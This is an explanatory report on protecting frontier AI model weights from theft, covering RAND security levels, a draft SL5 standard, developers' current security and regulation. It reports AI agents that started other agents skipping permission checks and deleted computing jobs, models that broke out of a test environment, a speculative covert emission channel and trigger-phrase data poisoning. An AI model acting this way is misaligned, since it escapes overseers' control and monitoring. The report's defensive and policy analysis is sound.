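Even a complete set of controls may not work. An agency can keep every log that OMB requires and still overlook an intruder, and a company can say it uses hardware keys while its help desk resets them for anyone who sounds convincing. Realistic test attacks are a better check than a list of completed measures. At SL3, RAND recommends testing by an elite outside team with a substantial budget and access to the company's designs and code. That access would also let the team test what an insider could do.

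### What transfers, and which attackers it stops

RAND builds several of these controls into its security levels and makes them stricter at each level. It also refers to government standards, including NIST's framework for secure software development, NIST SP 800-171 (requirements for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information), and FedRAMP High (the strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified government data).

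| Level | CISA zero-trust stage | Logging and monitoring | Government standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Traditional | A record of who accessed sensitive assets | None |
| SL2 | Initial | Logs of all sensitive actions; tracking of copies of the weights | NIST's framework for secure software development |
| SL3 | Advanced | Automatic detection of unusual activity, plus checks by people | NIST SP 800-171 |
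| SL4 | Optimal | Hardware protection for the logs | FedRAMP High |

Phishing-resistant sign-in and CISA's phone advice transfer almost unchanged. So do patching by deadline and searching logs, although a developer should prioritize machines by how close they are to the weights. Zero trust and least privilege need much more redesign because research work is unpredictable. Briefings require few enough resources to be worth copying, despite weak evidence that they work.

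A developer that applied all of these controls consistently would be close to SL2 and should stop most OC2 operations, including phishing like TA419's. It would also hinder a criminal gang at OC3. The controls would do much less against an insider who misuses access rights that the job requires.

Everyday controls would not reliably stop an OC4 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. But states use simple methods when they can, as the attacks on officials show. Good everyday controls would force them to use a zero-day, recruit an employee or attack a supplier, each of which takes more effort than sending an email.

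## Which controls from classified networks carry over to AI developers

Governments keep classified information on separate networks in guarded buildings, under much stricter rules than they apply to ordinary office systems. These rules are the closest precedent for an AI developer trying to stop OC5 operations, the rare top-priority efforts of the most capable states. But classified networks mostly hold documents for people to read, while model weights are useful only when chips compute with them. The most detailed attempt to adapt these rules for AI developers is the draft SL5 standard, version 0.1, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026.

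### Who wrote the draft standard

The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. Lisa Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, chief executive of its host, the Institute for Security and Technology. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people. By the time of the draft, the technical track alone had 100 people, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators.

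The draft thanks contributors including Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security; Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief; Vijay Bolina, Google DeepMind's former security chief; Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA; and a former security chief of the US Agency for International Development. According to the draft, these people do not necessarily endorse everything in it, so the list is not evidence that any company plans to adopt the draft.

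The task force wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. In her talk, Thiergart had given a three-year target, which would mean mid-2028, so the schedule may already have slipped a little.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. Later versions should add the rest, building on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold information classified up to secret. The draft is mainly meant for a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Much of its design depends on the expectation that such a company will gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and would be impractical if that turned out to be wrong.

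### An isolated network and its weight enclaves

An air-gapped network has no network connection to the outside. The draft's SL5 network has no link to the internet or to the developer's ordinary office systems. Staff would use it to develop, train and run the models the developer considers most sensitive. It could include several data centres and offices joined by encrypted links, all inside the same air gap.

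An air gap stops hackers who take over an engineer's email account from moving from there to the weights, but it does not stop every attack. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces RAND's list of attack methods, which includes digital access to air-gapped networks. Software, data and spare parts still have to come in from outside, and an attacker can hide malicious code in any of them.

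Within the SL5 network, the draft confines the weights to isolated zones called weight enclaves. Only systems inside these enclaves can access the weights, and those systems train the model, run it or let researchers study its inner workings. Each enclave occupies a single building and may not have a direct network connection to another enclave.

Enclave machines run only programs that the developer has tested and digitally signed. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclaves, which means typing a command, looking at the result and trying something else. Much AI research is done this way, so the ban would hinder it.

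To limit the burden, the draft lets people and AI models run experiments with less thoroughly reviewed code elsewhere in the SL5 network, on machines with few privileges and no access to the weights. Researchers who wanted to examine the protected model itself would still have to wait for their code to be tested and signed.

### A limit on what can leave

A model is useless if its answers cannot leave the enclave. The draft therefore allows an outbound connection but requires hardware that caps its speed. The cap would slow even an undetected theft.

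Capping the speed of outbound data depends on the weights being much larger than the model's answers. In this respect, a developer has an easier task than an intelligence agency, because a speed cap would do little to protect a network of secret documents, where a single page can be worth stealing.

Thiergart and colleagues do not set a figure for the cap, but a rough calculation gives an idea of its size. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and a thief can compress them to 1.15 bits each, as Brown and colleagues did with a much smaller model. For the theft to take at least five years, even if the thief uses the whole connection, the cap can be no higher than about 7,300 bits a second. That is enough for about 13 million words of uncompressed text a day.

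Several hundred researchers could hardly read that much. But if one copy of the model writes 40 words a second, four copies running non-stop would use up the allowance, and a company that had automated its research would want to run far more. Compressing the text would help, and a larger model would permit a higher cap. The draft suggests other ways to reduce output, such as removing the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, or summarising results inside the enclave. The model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would carry out, but this would lose some of the benefit of the better model.

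### Links between sites

The draft requires two encryptors, devices that scramble everything passing through them, one after the other on each link between sites. The two must come from different suppliers, following an NSA practice called the "Rule of Two", so that a spy service that knew of a flaw in one product would still have to get past the other.

Buying the two encryptors from different suppliers doesn't protect the data if both products rely on the same mathematical method and someone breaks it. The NSA's December 2026 warning about AI companies' discoveries in cryptography makes this danger harder to dismiss. The same weakness could expose the encrypted drives that the draft uses for large transfers between enclaves. Using different methods in the two encryptors would reduce the risk.

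The encryptors must meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Agencies and their contractors can buy devices that meet a higher NSA standard, called Type 1, but other companies would need the government's cooperation to buy them. The authors are unsure whether Level 3 is enough. *AI Security Priorities* describes FIPS 140-3 as a useful basis for resisting tampering, but notes that its designers did not explicitly have state attackers in mind.

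The draft requires hardened conduits and alarms for cables that carry enclave traffic out of the protected area, even if the traffic is encrypted. This is stricter than the government's usual rules, which require these protections only for unencrypted traffic.

### Buildings and stray signals

A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building for handling the most sensitive classified information, built to US intelligence rules known as ICD 705. The draft applies some of these rules to every place with access to the SL5 network, including offices. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles conversations. The draft bans windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors, which stop anyone from slipping in behind them, and may not bring in wireless devices. Guards must respond to an alarm within five or fifteen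 minutes, depending on how the site stores sensitive material.

Computers also give off radio signals, and their power use varies with the work they do. A spy with sensitive equipment can sometimes recover data from either. Governments call protection against this TEMPEST. The draft requires shielding around the whole protected area, special power equipment, and shielded cabinets for machines that handle protected models. The cabinets should weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, though the draft does not settle whether they need that much. It also raises the speculative possibility that an advanced model might vary its machine's emissions to communicate secretly.

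This part of the draft should transfer well to offices, which resemble existing SCIFs. A large AI data centre uses far more power and cooling than an office, and every pipe and cable that enters is a possible gap in the shielding. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need a version of ICD 705 updated with extra rules for AI data centres. They also have not settled how to isolate power and cooling systems that several protected areas share.

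A government official normally decides whether a SCIF meets the rules. The draft gives this job to the company's chief security officer or a site security manager, though it questions how much assurance such self-certification provides. Self-certification is weaker than government certification because the certifier works for the company that wants to open the building.

### Checking suppliers

For hardware, the draft largely adopts existing NIST guidance on supply chains. The developer keeps a list of suppliers, assesses them continuously and requires them to pass its security rules on to subcontractors. It looks for counterfeits and inspects important parts for tampering, for example by X-raying them. If it cannot trust any available version of a critical part, it may have to commission its own.

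It also tests a sample of its AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that their security features work. Sampling is good at finding a fault that affects every chip but much worse at finding a few altered ones. Suppose a spy service has tampered with one chip in every thousand in a large delivery. A developer that tests 500 has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of them, and the test might miss a well-hidden change.

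The draft recommends buying from several suppliers where feasible, which is difficult for the most advanced AI chips because so few companies make them. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme approves suppliers of sensitive chips, but private companies can use it only if they work for the government. AI developers can therefore adopt the government's careful purchasing practices more easily than they can use its list of trusted suppliers.

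### Chips that hide weights from their own computer

AI developers run their models on accelerators, chips built to do very large numbers of calculations. An ordinary computer, called the host, controls each group of accelerators. Encrypting the stored weights is not enough to protect them, because the calculations require direct access to their values, as Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference.

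Confidential computing tries to close this gap with hardware that isolates data from the rest of the machine while a processor works on it. In the draft's version, the process would work as follows:

1. The accelerator uses a secret key built in at the factory to prove that it is genuine and runs approved software.
2. The system that holds the encrypted weights sends them only if this proof is valid.
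3. The accelerator blocks the host from reading its memory and then decrypts the weights.
4. It does the calculations and encrypts the results before giving the host access again.

Accelerators that work together would also encrypt the data they send each other, so a hacker with full control of the host would see only scrambled data. Classified networks offer no ready model for this, because most of their protection surrounds the computers rather than separating a chip from the machine that controls it.

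Chips on sale when the draft appeared did not fully meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their products' threat models. Scher and Thiergart had already warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

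Several permitted operations may also combine to do something forbidden. For instance, one operation might move data within the chip and another might send it out. To prevent this, Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has the accelerator check that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, a developer could combine operations into larger blocks and allow only blocks it has verified. It is unclear whether either approach is practical for training and other normal work.

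Progress on confidential computing has been slower than RAND hoped. In May 2024, RAND listed it among the measures that developers could introduce within a year. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still called the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial", although OpenAI was working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to close it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that confidential computing currently suits only smaller models. It cites 2025 research in which accelerators ran models about 12 times as fast, on average, as the CPUs that most protected systems rely on. The paper is probably too pessimistic about the hardware, since Nvidia's H100 accelerator also has a confidential mode. Its conclusion is sounder for defence against states, given the weaknesses in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators.

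### Sealed modules for weights

A more ambitious idea is to seal the weights and all the hardware needed to run the model in one device, which *AI Security Priorities* calls a secure weight module. Users could send it questions and receive answers, but it would have no command for reading out the weights. It could erase its contents if someone tried to open it.

Confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. A sealed module would have no operating system or other general-purpose software, which would remove many potential sources of flaws. Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that some of its protections work, which is probably impractical for an ordinary accelerator.

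Banks and governments already protect secret keys with sealed devices called hardware security modules. These are only a partial precedent, because they contain relatively simple chips and a weight module needs a full AI accelerator. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that the security features should slow the model by less than 10%. It cites estimates from leading firms that resistance to tampering by states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and predicts that the complete module will take several years.

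Part of the work might go faster. Scher and Thiergart described an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. They thought engineers could design and test one version of the surrounding system in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. They proposed the enclosure for checking compliance with AI treaties, which also requires protection against states. Both forecasts are for equipment that nobody has yet built at scale.

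Even a perfect module would not stop customers from using its answers for distillation, because the answers reveal something about the model. The module could give less detailed answers, add a little random noise or check for suspicious patterns of questions, but no one knows how to guarantee that these measures would be enough. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a module for secret keys can safely offer, and no comparable body of research exists for AI models.

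### What isolation allows and what it obstructs

Internal research is best suited to an air gap, because the people and AI models doing it can work inside the SL5 network and most of the data they need can stay there. Isolation is also most valuable for this research, since unreleased models are the most attractive to thieves.

The draft prohibits outside connections to the SL5 network, so a model that runs only there cannot serve customers over the internet. *CloakLM* (2026), a study of protecting weights on the machines that serve users, notes that companies have to run models for customers on rented chips, in shared data centres and in distant locations. They can control the machines used for training much more tightly.

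A developer could keep its best model on an air-gapped network and sell access to a weaker one. That may be acceptable to a company that earns most of its money from internal research, but it would be a great sacrifice for one that depends on customers. The developer could instead release the protected model after a few months, but it would then have to put copies on less secure machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. If so, the air gap would protect the developer's lead only until the release.

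Training across several sites is also difficult to secure. Sites that train one model together have to exchange gradients, which are calculated adjustments to the weights, and there are roughly as many gradients as weights. A connection fast enough for these exchanges is therefore also fast enough for a thief to copy the weights.

Scher and Thiergart proposed using the same fact to enforce a treaty. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections but a very slow external one could answer questions in text but could not efficiently join a larger training run. The draft's speed cap would hinder the developer's own training in the same way.

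The paper suggests, speculatively, that sites could train separately and exchange adjustments to the model once a day on encrypted drives. Conventional training exchanges them after every step, often within seconds, so the developer would need a different method that might work less well. A developer that can fit the whole training run into one building avoids this problem, but needs a very large building and enough power to supply it.

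Developers need a constant supply of outside data. Classified networks also import files and check them for malicious software, but ordinary-looking text can harm an AI model. An attacker might plant training examples that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. The draft requires the developer to hold all incoming data in a separate area until automatic checks have cleared it. People then review some or all of what the checks flag.

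According to the paper, the best available checks cannot reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. Human review won't solve this either, because reviewers see only what the automatic checks have flagged, and nobody could read all the data used to train a frontier model.

### What the authors have not settled

Thiergart and colleagues single out three questions that could change the whole design. They ask whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect harmful content in incoming data. They also ask whether long-distance links can ever be secure against states, even with several encryptors. If so, they might relax the rule about carrying large transfers on drives, which would make training across sites much easier.

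Other, narrower problems could also delay SL5. Suitable accelerators may not arrive in time. A link that shuts down whenever an encryptor fails is safe but unreliable, so the developer needs a backup that does not weaken the protection. The draft also does not settle how to apply the same vetting to foreign employees and overseas offices. Acknowledging these problems makes the draft more credible, but they mean that a company could not build an SL5 network from it today.

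### Whether the cost is worth it

The strongest objection is that a developer would fall behind if it adopted these rules and its rivals did not. Its researchers would wait for code approvals, work in windowless rooms and lose easy access to the internet. Nevo, who also helped write RAND's 2024 study, acknowledges that heavy spending on security puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same. He estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and argues that they are unlikely to be built without US government support.

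The reply is that developers do not have to accept the restrictions yet, but must start preparing now if they want the choice later, because chip security features have to be designed before manufacturing begins and shielding has to be part of a building's plans. By comparison, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) estimates that a company could introduce the 262 controls it lists within six to twelve months. Nevo writes that creating the option of SL5 does not by itself slow AI progress. He recommends starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch. Developers could use these sites to test the equipment, do sensitive work for government customers and, in an emergency, house a model that turns out to need more protection than expected.

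This reply is convincing for cheap preparations, such as telling chip makers what SL5 would require or leaving room for shielding in a new building. It is weaker for expensive ones, because a secure data centre costs nearly as much to build whether or not anyone uses its security features, and engineers cannot work on other projects while they design it.

The plan to switch SL5 on within six months also only postpones the slowdown to the point when the company's models are most valuable and competition is perhaps at its fiercest. The new protections could not recover weights that a spy had already copied.

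Timing is a problem for supporters too. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028, which could be before SL5 is ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the present path, AI will probably reach the paper's thresholds for automated research before anyone achieves SL5. If so, developers will need temporary measures that take less than two or three years to prepare. Isolating the weights on fewer machines and capping outbound traffic would be good candidates, since neither requires new chips or a fully shielded building.

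The people calling for an early start are not fully independent. Nevo is also a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, and Bolina and two others thanked in the draft helped write that agenda. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three separate judgements would be. Even so, the long lead times for chips and buildings are easy to believe.

### How the controls transfer

The comparison below is an assessment based on the draft and the objections to it. It leaves out confidential accelerators and sealed weight modules, which have no close equivalent on classified networks.

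| Control | Does it transfer? | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| Two encryptors from different suppliers | As is | Links between sites work much as they do on classified networks |
| SCIF construction for offices | As is | The rooms and the work done in them are similar |
| Supplier records and hardware inspections | As is | NIST's guidance already applies, though few companies make advanced AI chips |
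| Air gap for internal research | With changes | Weight enclaves add a second layer of isolation, and experiments need space outside them |
| Running only approved code | With changes | Full testing and signing applies in the enclaves, with looser rules elsewhere |
| Control of outbound data | With changes | A speed cap based on the size of the weights supplements checks on content |
| Shielding for data centres | With changes | The design has to allow for much more power and cooling |
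| Screening of incoming data | With changes | Checks must find harmful training data as well as malicious software, and no reliable method exists |
| Staff vetting and two-person rules | With changes | Private checks replace security clearances |
| Air gap for a public service | Does not transfer | Customers need a connection to the model |
| Official approval of secure buildings | Does not transfer without government help | The company would have to certify itself |
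| NSA Type 1 encryptors and the Trusted Foundry programme | Do not transfer without government help | Only agencies and their contractors normally have access |

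## How well AI developers are protected now and who could require more

An isolated network like the one in the draft SL5 standard is years away, so for now the weights depend on developers' existing protection. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. This is the RAND level that should stop most criminal gangs and lone insiders but not states.

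### A rating from unnamed sources

Reuters could not verify the report, and according to Daily Sabah, neither company immediately answered its questions. The published accounts do not identify who carried out the assessments, when, or on which systems. RAND's levels are not a checklist, so two competent assessors could easily grade the same company differently. A company may also protect its newest model much better than its older ones.

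One critic, Brianna Rosen, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen is a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security. She is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Her statement makes the rating more believable, but she may have relied on the same assessments as the unnamed sources.

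Anne Neuberger, the former White House cyber adviser who described the Salt Typhoon intrusions, also led intelligence operations at the NSA. She told the newspaper that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that stopping advanced state attackers would take more investment and cooperation with governments. According to Protothema, OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies these outlets reported.

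The appeal to cooperation is reasonable for SL4 and SL5, which involve threats that companies know little about, but it is a poor excuse for falling short of SL3. RAND estimated that introducing the SL3 controls would take a year at most, and none of them depends on secret intelligence. If both the estimate and the newspaper's account are right, the companies could have reached SL3 by now but chose to spend their money and engineers' time on other things.

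### What Anthropic promises and what it admits

Anthropic has published more about its weight security than most developers have, mainly through its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing the dangers of its models. The policy has its own scale of AI Safety Levels, and the third level, ASL-3, is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls "primarily targeting threats from sophisticated non-state actors".

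Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard that same month. Its log of policy changes shows that the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). From 14 May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 covers lone insiders. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 in full but not SL3, which makes Rosen's judgement of Anthropic more plausible.

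Anthropic repeated the exclusion in a risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarises the appendix on weight security. Anthropic wrote that its protections were designed against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, not against sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days. It added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. Anthropic can judge its own defences well, but it sees much less of its rivals' and has an interest in saying that nobody does better.

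The appendix lists ten controls. Several are familiar from government practice, such as hardware security keys, separate network segments and central monitoring for unusual activity. Others apply more directly to the weights:

- Two people must approve access to the weights.
- A limit on outbound bandwidth slows any attempt to copy them.
- Machines run only approved software.
- Staff with powerful cloud accounts must sign in again every hour.

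Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. This keeps useful information from attackers, but outsiders also cannot tell whether, for example, the bandwidth limit covers every place where Anthropic keeps the weights.

Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies, and it thinks attackers' abilities may improve faster than its defences. It also accepts that measures against distillation and stricter customer checks make theft relatively more attractive.

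Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends much stronger security for the industry than Anthropic promises to adopt alone. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy recommends RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because a company that moved to SL4 alone would bear costs that its rivals avoided. But the recommendation won't protect any model weights until someone acts on it.

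### Controls that failed without anyone noticing

Some incidents in the August report show how controls can fail. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines that held very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic was not monitoring any of them and learned about them only when one deleted a large number of computing jobs.

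Anthropic believes the deletion was an accident, but it has no monitoring record that could confirm this. Nothing suggests that the agents accessed model weights. The incident is still worrying for weight security, because an intruder using that employee's account might also have escaped the automated monitoring. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee and every use of sensitive machines.

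In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the contractors could use Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could ask the model questions but did not obtain its weights.

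A third failure lasted eleven months. Anthropic had switched off filters for dangerous biological requests on traffic from about 50,000 outside contractors, and the same setting stopped its systems from recording what the filters would have flagged. The failure did not involve theft, but a mistake in a bandwidth limit or an access rule could also go unnoticed if it disabled the relevant alarm. This is a good reason for someone other than the operator to test security controls regularly.

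These examples all come from Anthropic because it chose to publish them. They do not show that its security is worse than that of companies that publish less.

### What other developers have disclosed

Most of the public detail about OpenAI's security comes from another *Financial Times* report, published in July 2025. According to that report, OpenAI protected its weights with a "deny-by-default" rule, under which nothing could connect to the internet without specific approval, and kept much of its technology on systems cut off from outside networks. It had also hired a new security chief, Dane Stuckey, and put Paul Nakasone, a retired US general, on its board to oversee protection against cyber threats.

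OpenAI limited the number of people who knew about new algorithms through a policy called "information tenting". While it was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in shared offices. Wilkins adds in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that fingerprint scanners controlled access to some areas. These are sensible measures against both spies and rival employers.

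The measures do not show which attackers OpenAI could stop. A ban on internet connections can fail through its exceptions or through flaws in the software that enforces it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so at least one OpenAI test environment did not contain them. OpenAI may protect the machines that hold its weights more strictly than its test environments, but the incident is a reason to ask for evidence that it does.

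Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 recommended security roughly equal to RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with hacking or weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. xAI's framework of August 2025 aimed to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor". Of the targets described here, only DeepMind's SL4 for models that could automate AI research was high enough to withstand a standard operation by a leading state.

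### Who checks the promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was only 34% (Anthropic), the median was 18%, and the lowest was 8% (Cohere). A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could make up much of the shortfall with known solutions.

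The scores cover every kind of serious AI risk, and weight security is only one part. They measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with excellent security and a vague policy would score badly. The findings on oversight are more useful here. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many policies used phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard to show that a company has broken a promise.

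The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Anthropic's May 2025 change also weakened its commitments, though the company recorded it in a public log.

Anthropic has taken some steps towards outside review. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, has been able to request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust did not request one for the August report (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Early in the year, a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The test covered how Anthropic monitors its AI agents, but not whether a spy could copy the weights.

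In December Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. These evaluators could check weight security as well as the models' behaviour if they had the right skills and the companies let them see the relevant machines.

### What only governments can supply

Rosen told the Financial Times that developers needed classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the US government. A company can buy hardware keys and hire security engineers, but it cannot intercept a foreign spy service's messages. The most useful intelligence would be a specific warning, for example that a spy service has compromised a particular supplier or is trying to recruit a particular engineer. Germany's domestic intelligence service gave the German parliament a specific warning during the 2015 break-in.

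Intelligence sharing would give a developer only some of what the government knows, and the developer could not be sure what was missing. Some of its staff would need clearances, and an agency may withhold information to protect its source. An agency that uses a zero-day for its own spying also has a reason not to tell the developer about it.

Governments can also lend their own attack teams to test a company's security. Private testers can imitate a criminal gang well, but intelligence agencies know methods that no private company has seen. A test by such a team would give much better evidence about SL4 than any written assessment. It would also show the agency in detail how to break into the company, which would have to trust the agency to keep that knowledge safe and not use it.

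Help with vetting is the third thing companies cannot buy. The US presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers it in principle but does not require developers to accept it.

So far, the most visible government help has been advice from CISA and Britain's NCSC, along with the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models. A developer can learn about the danger it faces from those tests, but the published ones do not measure how well the developer guards the weights.

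### What the law requires

The European Union imposes the most direct legal duty. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate". Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

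The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks each signatory to name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It does not explicitly require protection against the most capable states. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the EU AI Act's duties still apply to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request information from developers and fine those that fail to comply.

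California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering. The focus on unreleased models makes sense because thieves have the most reason to steal those.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about half a percent of what Google reportedly spent training Gemini Ultra, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a large developer's decisions. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law also gives companies an incentive to promise less, since that leaves them fewer promises to break. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will add duties for large developers.

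The United States has no federal law that sets a security level for model weights. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. An auditor with enough access could find the kind of failures that Anthropic disclosed in August. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

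### Lessons from other dangerous industries

Other industries have faced the same question. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), writing for RAND, studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care organisations. They concluded that a successful regime needs four elements, and that companies comply less when any of these is weak:

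- **Leadership and capacity:** someone with the authority, money and expertise to run the regime.
- **Requirements:** a clear statement of what companies must protect and how.
- **Verification:** audits, inspections or reports that show whether they do.
- **Enforcement:** penalties, or the loss of a benefit such as a government contract.

American rules for protecting model weights are weak in four ways. No federal agency is responsible for weight security, NIST has not finished its controls for AI developers, companies mostly check their own security, and California's fines are small. The EU has a responsible office and penalties, but its basic requirement is vague.

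Nuclear power is the closest precedent for verification. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long defined the attackers that a plant must be able to repel, then tested plants with mock attacks. An AI regulator could do the same with a hacking team. But the commission has also said in its rules that plant owners need not defend against an attack by a foreign enemy of the United States, because that is the government's job. This supports the AI companies' view that they cannot be solely responsible for stopping states. However, the armed forces can deter an open attack on a nuclear plant, but theft over a network may be over before any government knows about it.

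Security regulation can be fragile. The federal programme for securing dangerous chemical plants, for example, lost its legal authority in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it. Companies could keep the security measures they had invested in, but inspectors could no longer require them to.

### Four ways to require more

Mitch and colleagues compare three possible regimes for AI developers with a fourth approach that relies on voluntary cooperation. The ratings below are theirs.

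| Approach | Who takes part | Who checks | Penalty | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | Every developer of high-risk models | Government inspectors and attack teams | Graduated penalties; suspension of operations | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Outside assessors | Loss of approval | Medium | Medium |
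| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Loss of certificate; public disclosure | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | No formal regime | None | Low | Low |

Only the first option explicitly lists protection against states as a goal, but it would need an act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department. The second could start sooner because the White House can change purchasing policy without a new law, but a developer that found the rules too strict could stop selling to the government. The third would benefit from the industry's technical knowledge, but companies that write their own standard have a reason to make it easy to meet.

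The ratings are the researchers' judgements and depend on how well each regime is run. A new institute would have to hire people who can assess defences against the world's best hackers, and AI companies pay such people far more than governments do. Without them, a strict law could create a lot of paperwork but do little to improve security.

The government could also combine these approaches by immediately offering companies intelligence and test attacks, making SL3 a condition for selling to federal agencies, and using what it learns to write a law. This would be better than waiting for a law, which could take years.

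### The case for requiring more, and the objections

The best argument for a legal requirement is that a developer bears only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and a $200 million security measure would reduce the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The measure is worth only $100 million to the developer, so it would be reasonable for the developer not to buy it, even though it is worth $1 billion to society as a whole. These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real ones, but preventing a theft is worth more to society than to the developer whenever the stolen model would harm other people.

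Competition widens the gap. Rosen said that stronger security would slow the improvement of models and carry a real economic cost, which puts a developer that strengthens its security alone at a disadvantage. A rule that applied to all the leading American developers would remove that disadvantage among them, but they would still be at a disadvantage against Chinese developers, some of which publish their weights and so have little to protect after release.

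The most serious economic objection is that, if open models are only about four months behind, a strict rule for every released model would slow American companies to protect a lead that soon disappears. The objection is weaker for unreleased models with unusual abilities. A rule limited to those models, as California's is, would avoid much of the slowdown.

Security rules could also give the largest companies an advantage over smaller ones. Many of RAND's SL3 controls cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, which can spread the expense over far more revenue. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching the requirements to each company's level of risk and ability to comply. That would help most start-ups, but a small company that built a very dangerous model would still need expensive protection, because its size would not deter thieves.

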